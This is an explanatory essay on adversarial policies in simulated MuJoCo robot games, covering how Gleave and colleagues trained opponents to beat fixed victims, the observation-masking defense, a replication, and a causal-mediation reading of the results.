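# Masking the opponent's observed state as a defense against adversarial policies

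## The games, the trained players and the attack

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular player whose own learning has stopped. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, a policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns what a player observes into its next action. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such opponents against simulated robots that could already run, wrestle and take penalty kicks. Several of these opponents won most of their games while lying on the ground in contorted poses, without blocking or touching the player they beat. Gleave and colleagues then masked the player by replacing the part of its input that describes the opponent's position with a constant. In the clearest case, the masked player almost stopped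 losing to the adversarial policy but lost more often to ordinary opponents.

### The simulator and the games

The games run in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics simulator. According to DeepMind's *Overview*, the company Roboti first developed it. DeepMind acquired it, made it free to use in October 2021 and published the source code in May 2022. A robot in MuJoCo is a tree of rigid bodies, and each joint adds a way for a body to move relative to its parent in the tree. The simulation advances in small timesteps. At each one, the program takes the forces that the robot's motors apply, calculates the contact forces between bodies and with the floor, and computes the next positions and velocities. The movements aren't scripted, so a robot that controls its joints badly falls over.

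Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built a set of two-player contests on this simulator, mostly at the company OpenAI. They used two kinds of body. The humanoid has 17 motorised joints and two legs, and has to balance all the time. The "ant" has 8 motorised joints and four legs, and stays up with little effort. Gleave and colleagues attacked players in four of these contests:

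- You Shall Not Pass: two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner does not.
- Kick and Defend: a penalty shootout between humanoids. The kicker wins if the ball goes between posts six units apart. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided it stays within three units of the goal. The starting positions of both players and the ball vary at random.
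- Sumo Humans: two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by still standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants: the same contest with ant bodies.

The first two games help an attacker because the blocker or goalie wins whenever the runner or kicker fails, whatever the reason, so it need not do anything well itself. Sumo has no such default win. A player that falls over loses, and the game is a draw if time runs out with both players still standing.

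Bansal and colleagues scored the games somewhat differently. Their blocker earned 1,000 points for stopping the runner if the blocker was standing at the end, and nothing if it had fallen. Their goalie earned a 500-point bonus if it was standing at the end of a successful defence. The opponents in the original training therefore had good reason to learn to stay upright, whereas the adversary of Gleave and colleagues earns its reward for a win in any posture.

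Gleave and colleagues also changed a rule in Sumo. In the original, the match was a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. They count that fall as a loss, so that an opponent can win without contact.

### What each player observes

A player's only input at each timestep is a list of numbers giving the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The mask overwrites the entries for the opponent's position, of which there are 24 for a humanoid and 15 for an ant.

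Bansal and colleagues describe further entries in the list. A humanoid also receives data on how its mass is distributed and on the forces in its motors. In Sumo, the list includes the direction of the player's torso, each player's distance from the edge of the ring and the time left. In Kick and Defend, it includes the ball's position relative to the player and the goalposts. The list does not include the opponent's speed or the forces on the opponent's body.

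An opponent can therefore influence a player in two ways. It can interfere physically, by making contact, obstructing the player or blocking the ball, and it can change the player's input by moving, because that input includes the opponent's pose. In ordinary play the two happen together, since a blocker that raises an arm both changes the runner's input and puts an arm in the runner's way.

In You Shall Not Pass, the network that processes these lists computes each action from the current list alone. In Kick and Defend and both Sumo games, it is an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from earlier timesteps. Both types of network output a probability distribution over motor commands, and the player's action is a random draw from it.

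### How the players learned

The players learned through self-play, competing against current or older versions of each other. *Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI's short account of the project, explains that this method always keeps the difficulty about right because the opponent improves along with the player.

Self-play is hard to start because a humanoid that moves at random cannot stand, let alone score a goal. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with an easier reward $s_t$, given at every timestep for actions such as standing up and moving forward, and phased it out in favour of the reward $R$ for winning or losing. With a weight $\alpha_t$ that falls steadily to zero, a player's reward is $\alpha_t s_t$ during the game, plus $(1-\alpha_t)R$ at the last timestep. The easier reward played a part in only about the first 10 to 15% of training, after which players were rewarded only for the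 result.

When each player trained against only the newest version of its rival, one side tended to pull ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues got better results by drawing the opponent at random from older versions. In humanoid Sumo, players trained against only the newest rival won 25% of their games against players trained on other schedules, while those whose rivals came from the more recent half of the training history won 63%.

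Blockers learned to raise a hand in the runner's path, and runners learned to duck under it. Kickers moved quickly left and right in front of the ball to fool the goalie, and wrestlers took a stable stance and butted with their heads. OpenAI also reported that players became so closely fitted to particular opponents that they failed against new ones with different characteristics. It addressed this by training each player against several opponents, including others learning in parallel.

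OpenAI released the trained players, and Gleave and colleagues attacked those instead of training their own. Gleave later told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that this seemed fairer, because nobody could blame a result on faulty training. The release includes one pair of players for You Shall Not Pass, three for Kick and Defend, three wrestlers for Sumo Humans and four for Sumo Ants. They had trained for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. The trained player under attack is called the victim, and its network weights never change. An ordinary opponent is a player from the same self-play training.

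These victims were trained through self-play, which gave some reason to expect them to be hard to exploit. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a Nash equilibrium policy, even an opponent who knows the policy fully. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, describes self-play as a popular way to approximate such an equilibrium. Attacking a victim trained this way therefore also tests how close the approximation came.

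### The attack

Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning added small, carefully computed errors to the victim's input. That requires access to the victim's sensors, which an attacker seldom has. For example, another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records only through their own driving. Gleave and colleagues allow the attacker to control only the opponent's body. The simulator limits how far the joints can bend and prevents limbs from passing through each other.

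Each contest is modeled as a two-player Markov game, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player ($A_\alpha$ for the adversary and $A_\nu$ for the victim), a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions, and a reward function for each player. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones.

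Such games are awkward to solve when both sides are learning, because each player's best policy depends on what the other is currently doing. Fixing the victim removes the difficulty. If the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ never changes, its action in a given state is a draw from a fixed distribution, and from the attacker's side it is one more piece of the environment, like gravity or friction. The attacker can fold it into the transition function and the reward:

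$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad R'_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s).$$

This leaves a Markov decision process, the single-player problem that standard reinforcement learning algorithms address. (For a victim with memory, the contents of the memory have to count as part of the state.) The attacker looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ that maximises the expected value of

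$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,R_\alpha\!\left(s^{(t)},a_\alpha^{(t)},s^{(t+1)}\right),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones.

The reward is sparse. The adversary receives it only at the end of a game, and it is positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Only the final term of the sum can therefore be nonzero. Nothing in the reward favours odd poses or penalises contact, so the adversaries learned their strange behaviour through trial and error alone.

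The attacker can play against the victim without limit and sample its actions, but cannot see its network's weights or activations (the values inside the network as it runs). Without the weights, the attacker cannot write down $T_\alpha$, even with full knowledge of the physics, and has to learn by playing. The attack also assumes that the victim stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues justify this by pointing out that developers commonly deploy trained models with static weights, and that makers of safety-critical systems have particular reason to update rarely because real-world testing is expensive.

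Gleave and colleagues trained the adversaries with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that plays batches of games, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims with the same algorithm. Each adversary started from scratch and trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as its victim. This took around eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points, kept the best, and measured win rates over 1,000 games for each pairing.

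### What the adversaries do, and how often they win

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker won 47% of its games against the victim, which plays the runner; the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker drops to the ground, lies there in a twisted position and never stands up. The runner falls over even though the blocker neither obstructs nor touches it.

The adversarial goalie in Kick and Defend makes no attempt to block the ball. Gleave told Filan that it "just fell over and wriggled around on the ground", and that the kicker then fails to kick the ball properly and sometimes falls as well. An opponent that flails at random looks much the same but is far less effective. Slides for a talk by Gleave and colleagues give win rates against the middle one of three victims, ranked by how much the adversary gained over an ordinary goalie. The ordinary goalie won 80% of games against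 this kicker, and the adversary won 93%. The gain looks small because the kicker was already losing four games in five.

Gleave and his coauthors made the goalie the adversary rather than the kicker because that worked slightly better in early trials. Gleave suspects that a kicker could also learn such an attack, but that it would be harder because the kicker would have to make the goalie fail and then get up and score.

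In Sumo Humans, the easiest version of the attack fails because an adversary that lies down loses. The adversary instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. The first of the three victims fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the second and third victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did; the slides give the ordinary opponent's win rate against the second victim as 71%. Still, an adversary that hardly wrestles came fairly close to an opponent with hundreds of millions of timesteps of practice. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Ants are harder to topple, and the adversary also controls fewer of the numbers that the victim observes, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the result.

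Other researchers have since run the same attack as a baseline for their own attacks and got weaker results from it. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, played 1,000 games per pairing against the released players. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, report success rates for the attack but give no comparable figure for ordinary opponents.

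| Share of games won by the opponent | You Shall Not Pass | Kick and Defend | Sumo Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent, Gleave and colleagues | 47% | 80% | 71% |
| Adversary, Gleave and colleagues | 86% | 93% | 62% |
| Ordinary opponent, Bui and colleagues | 38% | 28% | 7% |
| Same attack, Bui and colleagues | 56% | 48% | 22% |
| Same attack, Jiang and colleagues | 51% | 68% | 37% |

The Sumo row in Bui and colleagues' data is probably less of a contradiction than it looks. They note that a victim can easily get a draw by throwing itself to the ground without touching its opponent, so they kept the original rule on untouched falls. Counting draws as well raises the adversary's 22% to 61%. In Sumo Ants, they found that the adversary won 10% of games while an ordinary opponent won 39%, which agrees with the poor result there.

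The gap in You Shall Not Pass is harder to explain, because that game has no draws. Some shortfall is to be expected, since Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five adversaries and people who re-run an old attack for comparison have less reason to tune it. In the re-run by Bui and colleagues, the adversary still won more often than the ordinary opponent in both of the lopsided games, by 18 and 20 percentage points. Reaching 86% also seems possible for this kind of attack. Jiang and colleagues reached 85% in You Shall Not Pass, 91% in Kick and Defend and 65% in Sumo Humans by having a language model write the adversary's reward function and by training the adversary further on the moments when a mistake is most damaging to the victim.

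## How the mask works and what it did

Gleave and colleagues' adversaries won without touching the victim, which suggested that the victim lost because of what it observed. To test this, the researchers built a mask that hid the opponent from the victim, then ran the games again. Their slides also list the masked victim as a defense, alongside retraining. The mask takes almost no effort to apply, because whoever runs the victim needs to know only which inputs describe the opponent and doesn't have to train anything or understand the network.

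### What the mask overwrites

The mask sits between the simulator and the victim's network. At each timestep, it overwrites the entries for the opponent's position with stored constants and leaves the rest of the victim's input unchanged. As Gleave explains, the original policy then receives this altered observation. The simulator moves both bodies as usual, so the victim can still run into the opponent.

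The mask overwrites 24 entries for a humanoid and 15 for an ant, which matches how MuJoCo stores the pose of a freely moving body. MuJoCo uses three numbers for the torso's location, four for its orientation, and one for the angle of each motorised joint (17 in the humanoid, 8 in the ant). The mask therefore hides the opponent's location, orientation and joint angles.

For the constants, Gleave and colleagues used a typical position from the start of a game. Whatever the opponent does afterwards, the masked victim's input describes an opponent that is still in its starting pose. If $p$ stands for the entries that describe the opponent, $s$ for all the other entries and $c$ for the constants, the masked victim's policy is

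$$\pi_\nu^{\text{mask}}(\cdot\mid s,p)=\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s,c).$$

Since $p$ does not appear on the right-hand side, the opponent's pose has no direct effect on the victim's action. The opponent can influence the action only by changing something in $s$, for instance by pushing the victim. In the games where the network has a memory, that memory is also built from masked observations, so the pose can't enter through memory either.

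A masked victim still observes its own joints and the forces on them, so it can detect a collision as it happens. A kicker also still observes the goalposts and the ball, including the ball's change of direction after a save. In Sumo, the victim's input includes each wrestler's distance from the edge of the ring, which Bansal and colleagues list separately from the opponent's pose. Gleave and colleagues count 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent in Sumo, the same as in the other games, so their mask apparently left that distance in place. A masked wrestler could then still observe how close its opponent was to the edge, but not which side of the ring it was on.

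Gleave and colleagues used the same adversarial policy against the normal and the masked victim, and left the victim's weights unchanged. The adversary had been trained to beat the unmasked victim, still observed the victim fully, and was not retrained against the masked one. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the mask alone.

### The result in You Shall Not Pass

Gleave and colleagues found the largest effect in You Shall Not Pass:

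| Share of games won by the blocker | Normal victim | Masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Over the 1,000 games of each pairing, random variation usually moves a win rate near 50% by no more than about three percentage points either way, and a rate near 1% by less than one point.

The masked runner beats the adversary and is much weaker, though not helpless, against an opponent that really blocks. It won 22% of its games against the ordinary blocker, down from 53% without the mask. Gleave put this more strongly in an interview with Filan (2020), saying that masked victims do "terribly" against normal opponents because they can't see them coming.

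The four numbers also show when the mask would pay off. Suppose that a share $q$ of the runner's games are against this adversary and the rest are against the ordinary blocker. The masked runner wins more games overall if

$$0.99q+0.22(1-q)>0.14q+0.53(1-q),$$

which holds when $q$ is above about 0.27. A runner that meets the adversary in fewer than about a quarter of its games does better without the mask. The calculation assumes that the adversary goes on playing as it learned to play against the unmasked runner.

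Gleave and colleagues give no masked win rates in their text for the other games, but they describe the pattern as particularly clear in You Shall Not Pass and the trend elsewhere as similar. A similar trend is expected in Kick and Defend. As Gleave told Filan, a kicker that can't see the goalie can still do well by kicking in a random direction, because the adversarial goalie isn't trying to stop the ball. There is less reason to expect it in Sumo, where a wrestler has to find its opponent to topple it. In Sumo Ants, the mask also could not have reduced the adversaries' wins by much, since they won at most 12% of their games.

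### A replication that matched in one game

An undated blog post, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reports an attempt to repeat the attack and the mask on the same released players. The replicators trained their adversaries with Stable Baselines 3, a PyTorch version of the library Gleave and colleagues used. They set the reward at 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for any other outcome.

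According to the post, the adversary won 71% of its games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, the three adversaries won 70%, 12% and 36%, and in Sumo Ants the attack failed against every victim. The 71% is well below the original 86%, but this kind of training is sensitive to the software used. HumanCompatibleAI's *better adversarial defenses*, the code for a later project on the same game, includes a note that its developers could not reproduce the earlier results with another library, even after searching for better settings. The mask involves no training, so this sensitivity can't explain what happened when the replicators applied it.

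They took the constants from the simulator just after it had placed both bodies, so that the masked entries described a natural pose. They then played the victims, with and without the mask, against four kinds of opponent: adversaries, ordinary opponents, a body that moves its joints at random, and a limp body whose motors apply no force. The table below gives the share of games the victim won. Sumo games can end in a draw, so the games a victim didn't win aren't necessarily losses. You Shall Not Pass has one victim and one opponent of each kind. For the other games, each figure is an average over all the pairings in the post's tables.

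| Share of games won by the victim | Adversaries | Ordinary opponents | Random movement | Limp body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass, unmasked | 30.1% | 48.9% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass, masked | 99.4% | 25.1% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Kick and Defend, unmasked | 29.1% | 43.4% | 58.6% | 54.2% |
| Kick and Defend, masked | 18.6% | 14.4% | 23.9% | 0.7% |
| Sumo Humans, unmasked | 43.4% | 20.5% | 9.8% | 16.1% |
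| Sumo Humans, masked | 11.9% | 9.1% | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Sumo Ants, unmasked | 65.1% | 38.4% | 68.4% | 66.7% |
| Sumo Ants, masked | 25.1% | 14.1% | 32.1% | 25.7% |

The first two rows agree closely with the original result. The mask cut the adversary's win rate from about 70% to under 1% and raised the ordinary blocker's from 51% to 75%. Gleave and colleagues don't discuss the results in the last two columns, where the masked runner won as often as the unmasked one against a blocker that flails or lies limp, so the mask doesn't impair its running.

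In the other three games, the masked victims won less often on average against every kind of opponent, including the adversaries. But the two Sumo games are weak evidence against the mask. In Sumo Ants, the replicators had no working attack, so a mask could only do harm. In Sumo Humans, draws make the figures hard to interpret. The unmasked victims won only 16% of games against a limp body that falls over by itself, probably because the replicators kept the original rule that a fall before any contact is a draw. If so, part of the drop in win rate against the adversaries, from 43% without the mask to 12% with it, may come from extra draws rather than losses.

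Kick and Defend is a better test because the attack worked there and draws don't obscure the results. The most informative result is against the limp goalie, where masking cut the kickers' win rate from 54% to less than 1%. A kicker gains very little from watching a motionless goalie, so losing that information should hardly matter. The damage must therefore come mainly from the constants that the mask put in.

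The individual pairings in Kick and Defend support this:

| Share of games won by the kicker | Victim 1, unmasked | Victim 1, masked | Victim 2, unmasked | Victim 2, masked | Victim 3, unmasked | Victim 3, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary 1 | 38.4% | 37.5% | 31.7% | 19.7% | 17.9% | 43.4% |
| Adversary 2 | 35.7% | 4.6% | 33.0% | 2.3% | 16.8% | 58.8% |
| Adversary 3 | 38.4% | 0.4% | 32.2% | 0.1% | 17.8% | 0.4% |
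| Ordinary goalie 1 | 58.1% | 4.2% | 33.3% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Ordinary goalie 2 | 57.7% | 0.5% | 33.4% | 27.5% | 37.6% | 19.5% |
| Ordinary goalie 3 | 57.7% | 2.0% | 35.4% | 2.0% | 39.0% | 32.5% |
| Random movement | 62.0% | 40.7% | 45.3% | 12.9% | 68.4% | 18.2% |
| Limp body | 60.4% | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Without the mask, each victim did about equally well against all three adversaries. With the mask, victim 1 won 37.5% of games against the first adversary and 0.4% against the third. It also won 40.7% against the randomly moving goalie and 0.5% against the limp one. A masked kicker can't observe which goalie it faces, and the unmasked results suggest that these two goalies get in the way of the ball about equally, so something else must have differed between the pairings.

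The most likely explanation is the constant used for the mask, since the game's starting positions are random. The replicators write that they kept the masked value static throughout "the run", but they don't specify whether a run is one game or the whole series for a pairing. If they froze one starting position for each series, each masked figure in the table reflects a single arbitrary position, and some positions suited the kicker far better than others. If they had used a new starting position for each game, these differences would have averaged out.

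On this reading, the mask can work in Kick and Defend too. Victim 3 won 58.8% of its games against the second adversary when masked, compared with 16.8% unmasked. The masked win rate is about the same as the unmasked victim's win rate against a limp goalie. But masking raised the kicker's win rate in only three of the 24 pairings.

The post's prose and its tables disagree in several places, which is a reason not to lean on any one figure:

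- In You Shall Not Pass, the prose has the masked victim winning 99.2% against the adversary, and the table has 99.4%. Against the ordinary blocker, the victim drops from 50.9% to 19.3% in the prose and from 48.9% to 25.1% in the table.
- The prose puts the masked victims below 4% "against every model" outside You Shall Not Pass. In the tables, only 12 of the 88 masked pairings in those games are below 4%.
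- The adversary's 81% in Kick and Defend roughly fits victim 3. Against victim 1, the table leaves it with no more than 62%.
- In Sumo Humans, the first adversary can't have won 70% of games against victim 1 if that victim won 37.4%, as the table has it.

The differences in You Shall Not Pass could come from two separate sets of games, and the original figure of 22% for the masked victim lies between the replicators' 19.3% and 25.1%. The 4% claim is harder to reconcile with the tables, but it may describe an earlier version of the experiment.

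### Relative and absolute positions

The replicators attribute their mask's failure in these games to relative positions in the input. An absolute position gives the opponent's location in the arena, while a relative position gives its location as measured from the victim and so changes when either of them moves.

In a one-dimensional example, the victim starts at 0 and the opponent at 2, so the opponent's relative position is 2. The victim then steps forward to 1 while the opponent stays still. The true relative position falls to 1, but the masked entry is still 2. With the victim at 1, that entry places the opponent at 3, as if it had stepped back as far as the victim stepped forward.

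| Victim's place | True relative position (opponent stays at 2) | Frozen entry | Opponent's place implied by the frozen entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

Let $x_t$ be the victim's position at time $t$, and let $p_0$ be the opponent's starting position. A frozen relative entry stays at $p_0-x_0$, which places the opponent at $x_t+(p_0-x_0)$, a point that moves with the victim. To keep the opponent at its starting position, the mask has to recalculate the entry as $p_0-x_t$ at each timestep. An absolute entry can stay frozen at $p_0$, because it refers to the same position wherever the victim moves.

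As the kicker walks up, the ball and the goalposts get closer in its input, but the goalie stays at the same distance, as if it were moving along with the kicker. If the kicker walks far enough, its input places the goalie behind the goal. In training, the game ended if the goalie strayed more than three units from the goal, so the network would have had little or no experience of acting on such an input. A wrestler in the same situation could walk towards its opponent without the opponent ever getting nearer in its input.

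The replicators write that Gleave and colleagues avoided this by updating the relative position as the victim moved. Only the replicators make this claim about the original code. Gleave and colleagues describe the masked entry as a static value for the opponent's position, which could mean either a fixed number in the input or a fixed place in the arena. If the replicators are right, the two teams tested different masks under the same name, so the results in Kick and Defend and Sumo don't contradict each other.

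The replicators did not update the mask because they considered updating it implausible for a "black box environment". This is a weak reason, because the black-box restriction in the original experiment applies only to the attacker. The mask belongs to the defender, who runs the victim and could track how far the victim has moved.

Their explanation also fits poorly with the published description of the games. Bansal and colleagues write that both kinds of body observe the opponent's relative position, with no exception for You Shall Not Pass. If that is accurate, the frozen blocker also moved along with the runner, and the mask worked anyway. The error may matter less to a runner than to a kicker, who has to reach a particular spot and strike a ball. A runner only has to keep going forward, and a blocker that stays at the same distance never gets close enough to require a dodge. Alternatively,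 the released code may differ from the paper's description and use absolute positions in You Shall Not Pass, as the replicators' account implies.

You Shall Not Pass also differs from the other games in ways besides its coordinates. Its victim is the only one whose network has no memory, and in a network with memory, small input errors at each step could have a growing effect. Its players also start face to face rather than at random positions. Any of these differences could explain why the replicators' mask failed in every other game, and their experiment does not separate their effects.

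The results in Kick and Defend suggest that relative coordinates are at most part of the explanation. Every masked game there has a goalie that moves along with the kicker, yet the win rates range from 0.1% to 58.8%. Playing the same games from the same starting position, once with a frozen entry and once with an updated one, would show how much the coordinates matter, but neither team reports this comparison.

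### What to put in place of the opponent

The scatter also raises the question of which constants to use. Both teams used a starting position, so there are no win rates for other constants, and any argument for or against those has to be based on how the network handles its input.

The replicators rightly rejected zeros, the obvious way to blank out part of a list, as unnatural. Three of the masked entries give the location of the torso, and a height of zero puts its centre at floor level. In relative coordinates, zeros also put the opponent in the same spot as the victim. The four entries for orientation form a quaternion, which represents a rotation with four numbers whose squares must add up to 1, so four zeros don't describe any orientation.

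The network's own processing makes matters worse. The code by HumanCompatibleAI includes a copy of a step from the original players' memoryless network that normalises observations. Normalising usually means subtracting the average value $\mu$ that an entry had in training and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how much it varied:

$$x' = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the height of the opponent's torso averaged 1.2 in training with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the mask overwrites that height with zero before normalisation, the network's first layer receives (0 − 1.2)/0.1 = −12, a value twelve standard deviations below the mean. Overwriting it with zero after normalisation is much milder, because a normalised zero represents the average height. But a set of averages need not be a pose that any body could take. If opponents in training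 leaned left half the time and right half the time, the average opponent stands upright. The squared components of an averaged quaternion also generally don't sum to 1, as a valid rotation requires.

A starting position avoids these problems. It is a real pose, and the victim saw it at the beginning of every training game. It becomes less natural as the game goes on, because the victim rarely saw an opponent still in its starting pose several seconds later. In You Shall Not Pass, the players always begin face to face, so a single stored position from a typical start is close to right for every game. In Kick and Defend, it will usually be wrong about where the goalie is from the first timestep. Taking the constants from the start of each game would correct that, and an attacker couldn't exploit this because the simulator sets the starting positions.

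The defender could also draw the masked entries from recordings of ordinary games. With a new draw at each timestep from $N$ recorded poses $p_1,\dots,p_N$, the masked victim's distribution over actions becomes an average:

$$\bar\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s,p_i).$$

This formula applies to the memoryless network. The advantage is that the result can't depend on a single unlucky constant, as it may have in the replication. The drawback is that the opponent appears to jump from pose to pose many times a second, which no real body can do. A network with memory would carry those jumps into later steps, and even a memoryless one might produce jerky movements that make the victim lose its balance.

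Replaying one recorded game from start to finish would give a smooth sequence instead, but the victim would then respond to moves that the current opponent isn't making. A runner that has learned to duck under a raised arm could duck when the recorded blocker raises one, even though nothing is above it. Each recorded location is also relative to where the victim was in that earlier game, so the mask would have to store the opponent's absolute position and recalculate the relative one from the victim's current position.

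A defender can easily screen any of these choices by playing the masked victim against a limp body in a game where the victim doesn't need to watch its opponent. In the replication data, the starting position passes this check in You Shall Not Pass, where the runner won 98.8% of games both with and without the mask, but all three masked kickers fail it.

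## What the result shows about how the attack works

In You Shall Not Pass, masking the adversary's pose from the runner cut the adversary's win rate from 86% to 1%, even though its body could still block the runner. If the adversary had been winning by getting in the way, it should have kept winning, perhaps more often, since a runner can't step over a limb it doesn't observe. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the adversary wins by making the victim observe things that lead it into bad actions, rather than by physical interference.

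The mask alone supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that this adversary almost never wins unless the victim observes it, but not that observation is enough to make the victim lose. If the adversary's pose made the runner veer and trip over the adversary's leg, the mask would prevent those falls too, even though each one involved a collision. Ruling this out requires a more exact account of what the experiment measured and separate evidence about contact.

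### A mediation problem

Many causes act partly through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The part of the drug's effect that passes through aspirin is indirect, and the rest is direct.

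In the masking experiment, the cause $X$ is the kind of opponent, either ordinary ($x^*$) or adversarial ($x$). The mediator $Z$ is the part of the victim's input that describes the opponent. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the opponent wins and 0 otherwise, so the average of $Y$ is the opponent's win rate. The observation route passes through $Z$, so it is the indirect effect. The direct effect covers everything else, including contact, obstruction and any advantage the opponent gets from the rules.

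The attack works through the victim's input, not the opponent's pose itself. An outstretched leg changes that input and can also trip the victim. Freezing the opponent's body would have blocked both effects, whereas the mask changes only the copy of the pose that the victim's network receives.

Pearl defines the controlled direct effect as the change in the average outcome when the cause changes and the experimenter holds the mediator at a chosen value $z$:

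$$\text{CDE}_z(x,x^*;Y)=E(Y_{xz}-Y_{x^*z}).$$

Here $Y_{xz}$ is the outcome with the cause set to $x$ and the mediator set to $z$. The total effect leaves the mediator free to respond to the cause:

$$\text{TE}(x,x^*;Y)=E(Y_x)-E(Y_{x^*}).$$

Medical researchers often have to estimate such effects from patients who chose their own aspirin dose. Gleave and colleagues set both the opponent and the input themselves, so they could read both effects off their win rates. In percentage points, with $c$ for the mask's constants, these are

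$$\text{TE}=86-47=+39,\qquad \text{CDE}_c=1-78=-77.$$

Replacing the ordinary blocker with the adversary therefore raises the opponent's win rate by 39 percentage points when the runner can observe its opponent, and lowers it by 77 when it can't. The drop is large because the ordinary blocker really blocks, while the adversary lies on the floor and barely obstructs a masked runner. Even though it can barely block, the adversary beats the normal runner more often than the ordinary blocker does.

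### Why the 116-point gap is not the observation route's share

Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect does not give the effect of the observation route. The result would be 39 − (−77) = 116 points, but no change in what the victim observes can move a win rate by more than 100 points. Chance does not explain the excess, since with 1,000 games per pairing it would usually shift the figure by no more than about five points.

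Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, explain when the subtraction fails. It gives the indirect effect only if the cause and the mediator don't interact, meaning that the effect of one doesn't depend on the value of the other. If they do interact, the remainder has no meaningful causal interpretation. Here the interaction is extreme, because masking the runner lowers the adversary's win rate by 85 points and raises the ordinary blocker's by 31. The gap is the sum of the two:

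$$116=(86-1)+(78-47)=85+31.$$

The 31 points arise because the runner can no longer dodge an ordinary blocker, which is unrelated to how the adversary wins.

A finer breakdown shows what the experiment left unmeasured. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a method, which it credits to VanderWeele, for splitting a total effect into four parts. Applying it here requires two more win rates, for games in which the runner's input doesn't match the body on the track:

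- $u$ is the opponent's win rate when the adversary's body is on the track but the runner's input describes what an ordinary blocker would be doing.
- $v$ is the win rate when an ordinary blocker is on the track but the runner's input describes what the adversary would be doing.

| Part of the total effect | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 1 − 78 | −77 |
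| Reference interaction (how the direct effect changes when the input goes from the constant to an ordinary blocker's pose) | (u − 47) − (1 − 78) | u + 30 |
| Mediated interaction (the extra effect of changing the body and the input together) | 86 − v − u + 47 | 133 − u − v |
| Pure indirect effect (changing only the input, with an ordinary blocker on the track) | v − 47 | v − 47 |

The four parts add up to 39 and the last three to 116, whatever $u$ and $v$ are. If $u$ were 5 and $v$ were 90, for instance, the last three would be 35, 38 and 43 points, and only the 43 would be due to the input alone. Since $v$ can't exceed 100, the pure indirect effect can't exceed 53.

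Gleave and colleagues didn't measure $u$ or $v$. Pearl points out that such quantities usually can't be measured in medicine, because they depend on how the same patient would behave both with and without the treatment. A simulator can restart a game from the same position, but a recording of the adversary from one game would soon stop matching another game in which the runner moved differently. An experimenter could avoid this problem by using two opponents, one that the runner observes but passes straight through, and a solid one that it doesn't observe.

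The direct effect also depends on the constants used to hold the mediator fixed. Pearl notes that in a linear system the effect is the same whatever the constants, but in a nonlinear one it generally isn't. He imagines a patient for whom a drug works only in combination with aspirin, so the drug has no effect when the aspirin dose is held at zero but does when the dose is held higher. A neural network that keeps a two-legged body upright is far from linear, so the −77 is specific to one starting pose. In the replication, the masked kickers lost nearly every game to a limp goalie, which suggests how much harm an unsuitable constant can do.

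The drop of 85 points is the better number for understanding how this adversary wins. It compares the same adversary with the same runner and changes only the runner's input, so it doesn't depend on the ordinary blocker. The choice of constants hardly affects it either, because the masked runner lost only 1% of games and a better constant could have increased the drop by at most one point.

### Opponents that are merely strange

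A runner that had only faced upright blockers might fail against any unfamiliar opponent. The masking result can't rule this out, because the mask would hide any strange opponent equally well. Gleave and colleagues therefore also tested the unmasked victims against randomly moving and limp opponents, which look unlike ordinary opponents but were not trained to exploit the victim.

In You Shall Not Pass, these opponents won less than 1% of games. A blocker wins that game whenever the runner fails to arrive, so this is strong evidence that seeing a body on the floor is not enough to make the runner fail. It also shows that a limp body rarely gets in the runner's way. The adversary's 86% win rate must come from particular movements it found in training.

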